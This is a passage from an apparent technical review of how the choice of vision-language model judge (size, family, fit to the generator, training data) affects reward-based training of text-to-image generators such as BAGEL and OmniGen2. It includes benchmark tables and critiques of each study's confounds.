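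InstructBLIP's small gain may overstate the real improvement, because the generator may have learned to score well with BLIP-style models in particular. Most of the gain comes from T2I-CompBench, which grades images partly with BLIP, an older model from the same family. The average gain on the other four benchmarks was only 0.6 points.

Wang and colleagues report a strong correlation between the judge's capability and the generator's results, but they rank the judges mainly by those same results. An independent test can rank them differently. InstructBLIP beat LLaVA-1.5 when Lin and colleagues tested VLMs on Winoground's counting items, but in Wang and colleagues' study it trained a much worse generator than LLaVA-1.5 did.

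The choice of prompts mattered more than the choice of judge. Training on only the easiest prompts gave an average of 40.85%, and training on only the hardest gave 42.38%, both far below the untrained generator. A developer who saw either result alone might wrongly attribute the drop to the judge.

### Nine judges for one generator

Huang and colleagues made the broadest comparison. They trained BAGEL with nine judges, including its own image-understanding branch, and always used the likelihood of the prompt as the reward. The TIIF columns show how well the generator followed short and long instructions.

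| Judge | GenEval | TIIF, short | TIIF, long |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84.0 | 75.2 | 78.6 |
| Gemma3-4B | 83.6 | 83.1 | 83.0 |
| Gemma3-12B | 87.5 | 82.0 | 82.6 |
| Gemma3-12B, before instruction tuning | 88.7 | 84.3 | 82.6 |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 84.5 | 80.4 | 80.0 |
| InternVL3.5-14B | 84.9 | 78.5 | 79.9 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 87.8 | 85.0 | 83.8 |
| Qwen3-VL-30B-A3B | 88.3 | 85.2 | 84.8 |
| Qwen3-VL-235B-A22B | 86.8 | 84.3 | 83.4 |
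| BAGEL's own branch | 89.5 | 85.1 | 84.3 |

The 235B judge did worse than the 8B and 30B judges from the same family on all three measures. The 4B Gemma judge beat the 12B version on both TIIF measures but not on GenEval. Even the weakest judges improved TIIF scores, which is good evidence that a modest VLM can help.

It is less convincing evidence that very large judges are worse. The three Qwen results differ by at most 1.5 points, and the table gives only one result per judge, with no indication of how much results vary between runs. "Larger" is also ambiguous, because the two largest Qwen models use only 3 billion and 22 billion parameters for each token, as their names indicate. By that count, the "30B" judge is the smallest of the three, and all three scores fall as active parameters increase.

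Huang and colleagues suggest that larger models use more of their capacity for reasoning and following instructions, while captioning ability levels off at a moderate size. The Gemma results support part of this. Of the two 12B versions, the one without instruction tuning trained the better generator on two of the three measures and tied on the other. A reward based on predicting a prompt makes little use of a model's reasoning. RewardDance's judges learned to compare images instead, which may be why increasing their size helped more consistently.

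A judge's strength also depends on what the developer wants to improve. When the researchers trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium on GenEval's own detectors, it scored 92.8 on GenEval and 75.3 on long TIIF prompts. With Qwen3-VL-8B as the judge, it scored 85.7 on GenEval and 84.6 on long TIIF prompts. Outside GenEval, Qwen3-VL-8B was the better judge for almost everything the researchers tested.

### Whether the judge's fit to the generator matters

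BAGEL's own branch gave the best GenEval score of the nine and nearly matched the 30B judge on TIIF. Huang and colleagues attribute this to the tokenizer, image encoder and training data that the branch shares with the generator, which should help it read the generator's images more reliably than an outside model can. They call the method Self-SpectraReward.

The result was similar for OmniGen2, another unified model. Training with its own 3B branch as the judge raised its average over four benchmarks from 79.7 to 84.9, while training with the 30B Qwen judge raised it to 83.7. The Qwen judge gave slightly better results on two of the benchmarks, and most of the overall difference came from long TIIF prompts.

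However, one of the paper's experiments weakens this explanation. BAGEL's branch can read an image through its usual image encoder alone or also take features from the generator's encoder. The results above used both. With the usual encoder alone, the scores were 87.8 on GenEval, 83.6 on short TIIF prompts and 84.7 on long ones. Qwen3-VL-8B, an outside model of similar size, scored 87.8, 85.0 and 83.8. So sharing training data and a tokenizer with the generator gave BAGEL's branch no clear advantage by itself. Adding the generator's features helped on two of the three measures, either because they suit this generator or because they contain more visual detail.

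Swapping the judges between BAGEL and OmniGen2 would help to settle this. If fit is the reason, each model should learn more from its own branch than from the other's. If BAGEL's branch is simply good at predicting prompts from images, it should be the better judge for both models.

*Generator-Aligned Reward Modeling with Target-Aware Bounded Optimization for Visual Generation* (Weng, Liang and colleagues, 2026) reports a more controlled test of fit. The test changed only the judge's training data and kept the judge's design, the generator and the training method the same. The judges are small classifiers, not VLMs, and each detects one attribute from the generator's compressed encoding of an image. The image version has six layers and, assuming a standard design, about 11 million parameters.

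Some of the training sets favored real images that resembled what the generator already produced. The full method also added real images with similar content but without the attribute, so that the judge couldn't rely on the subject or scene. Separate classifiers then measured how strongly the trained generator's outputs showed each attribute, as an average percentile:

| Judge's training data | Muscular | Oil painting | Vintage faded | Anime video |
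|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original generator) | 51.8 | 51.3 | 50.7 | 59.3 |
| Ordinary real examples | 57.3 | 74.5 | 72.9 | 68.6 |
| Generated examples only | 55.0 | 67.1 | 62.2 | 68.1 |
| Real examples near the generator's outputs | 59.2 | 73.8 | 75.6 | 69.2 |
| Full method | 62.9 | 76.1 | 74.4 | 68.7 |

A tiny judge can evidently improve a modern generator when the task is narrow enough. The full method beat ordinary real data on every attribute, by 5.5 points for muscular figures but only 0.1 for anime. Training the judge entirely on the generator's own images gave a lower average than ordinary real data every time, probably because the positive examples included the generator's weak attempts at the attribute. Matching the judge's training data to the generator's output seems to help when it guides the choice of real examples, but to hurt when generated images replace them.

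The grading is a reason to be cautious about these results. Weng and colleagues built the classifiers that measured the attributes and also used them to choose which checkpoint of each generator to report. People didn't grade the images.

### What each comparison isolates

Size, training data and scoring method change together in most of these experiments:

| Comparison | Intended difference | Other differences |
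|---|---|---|
| Wu and colleagues, 1B to 26B | Judge size | Possibly the components of the underlying models |
| Wang and colleagues, InstructBLIP and LLaVA | Judge capability | Model design and training data |
| Wang and colleagues, one question or several | Scoring method | None apparent |
| Huang and colleagues, within the Qwen family | Judge size | Active parameters don't follow total size |
| Huang and colleagues, between families | Model family | Size, training data and an extra instruction for InternVL |
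| Huang and colleagues, own branch or outside judge | Fit to the generator | Size, training data and extra image features |
| Weng and colleagues | Judge's training data | None apparent |

Differences in training algorithm can also distort comparisons between papers. BAGEL scored 89.5 on GenEval with its own branch as the judge, 4.5 points more than with AlphaGRPO, an earlier method that splits the prompt into questions. When Huang and colleagues used the same algorithm with both rewards, the gap fell to 1.5 points.

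To test weak judges directly, researchers could take several judges of the same design, measure their accuracy on images from a weak and a strong generator, and use each judge to train both generators, comparing the results at several points in training. This would show whether a stronger generator needs a more accurate judge, which the Seedream results suggest but don't prove.

Developers can do part of this test before training by having people label pairs of the generator's own images. About 45 pairs are enough to distinguish a judge that is right 65% of the time from a coin flip, by a margin of two standard errors. A judge that is right 55% of the time requires about 400 pairs. Developers need to repeat the test as the generator improves, because a judge that passes at the start may be close to guessing later.
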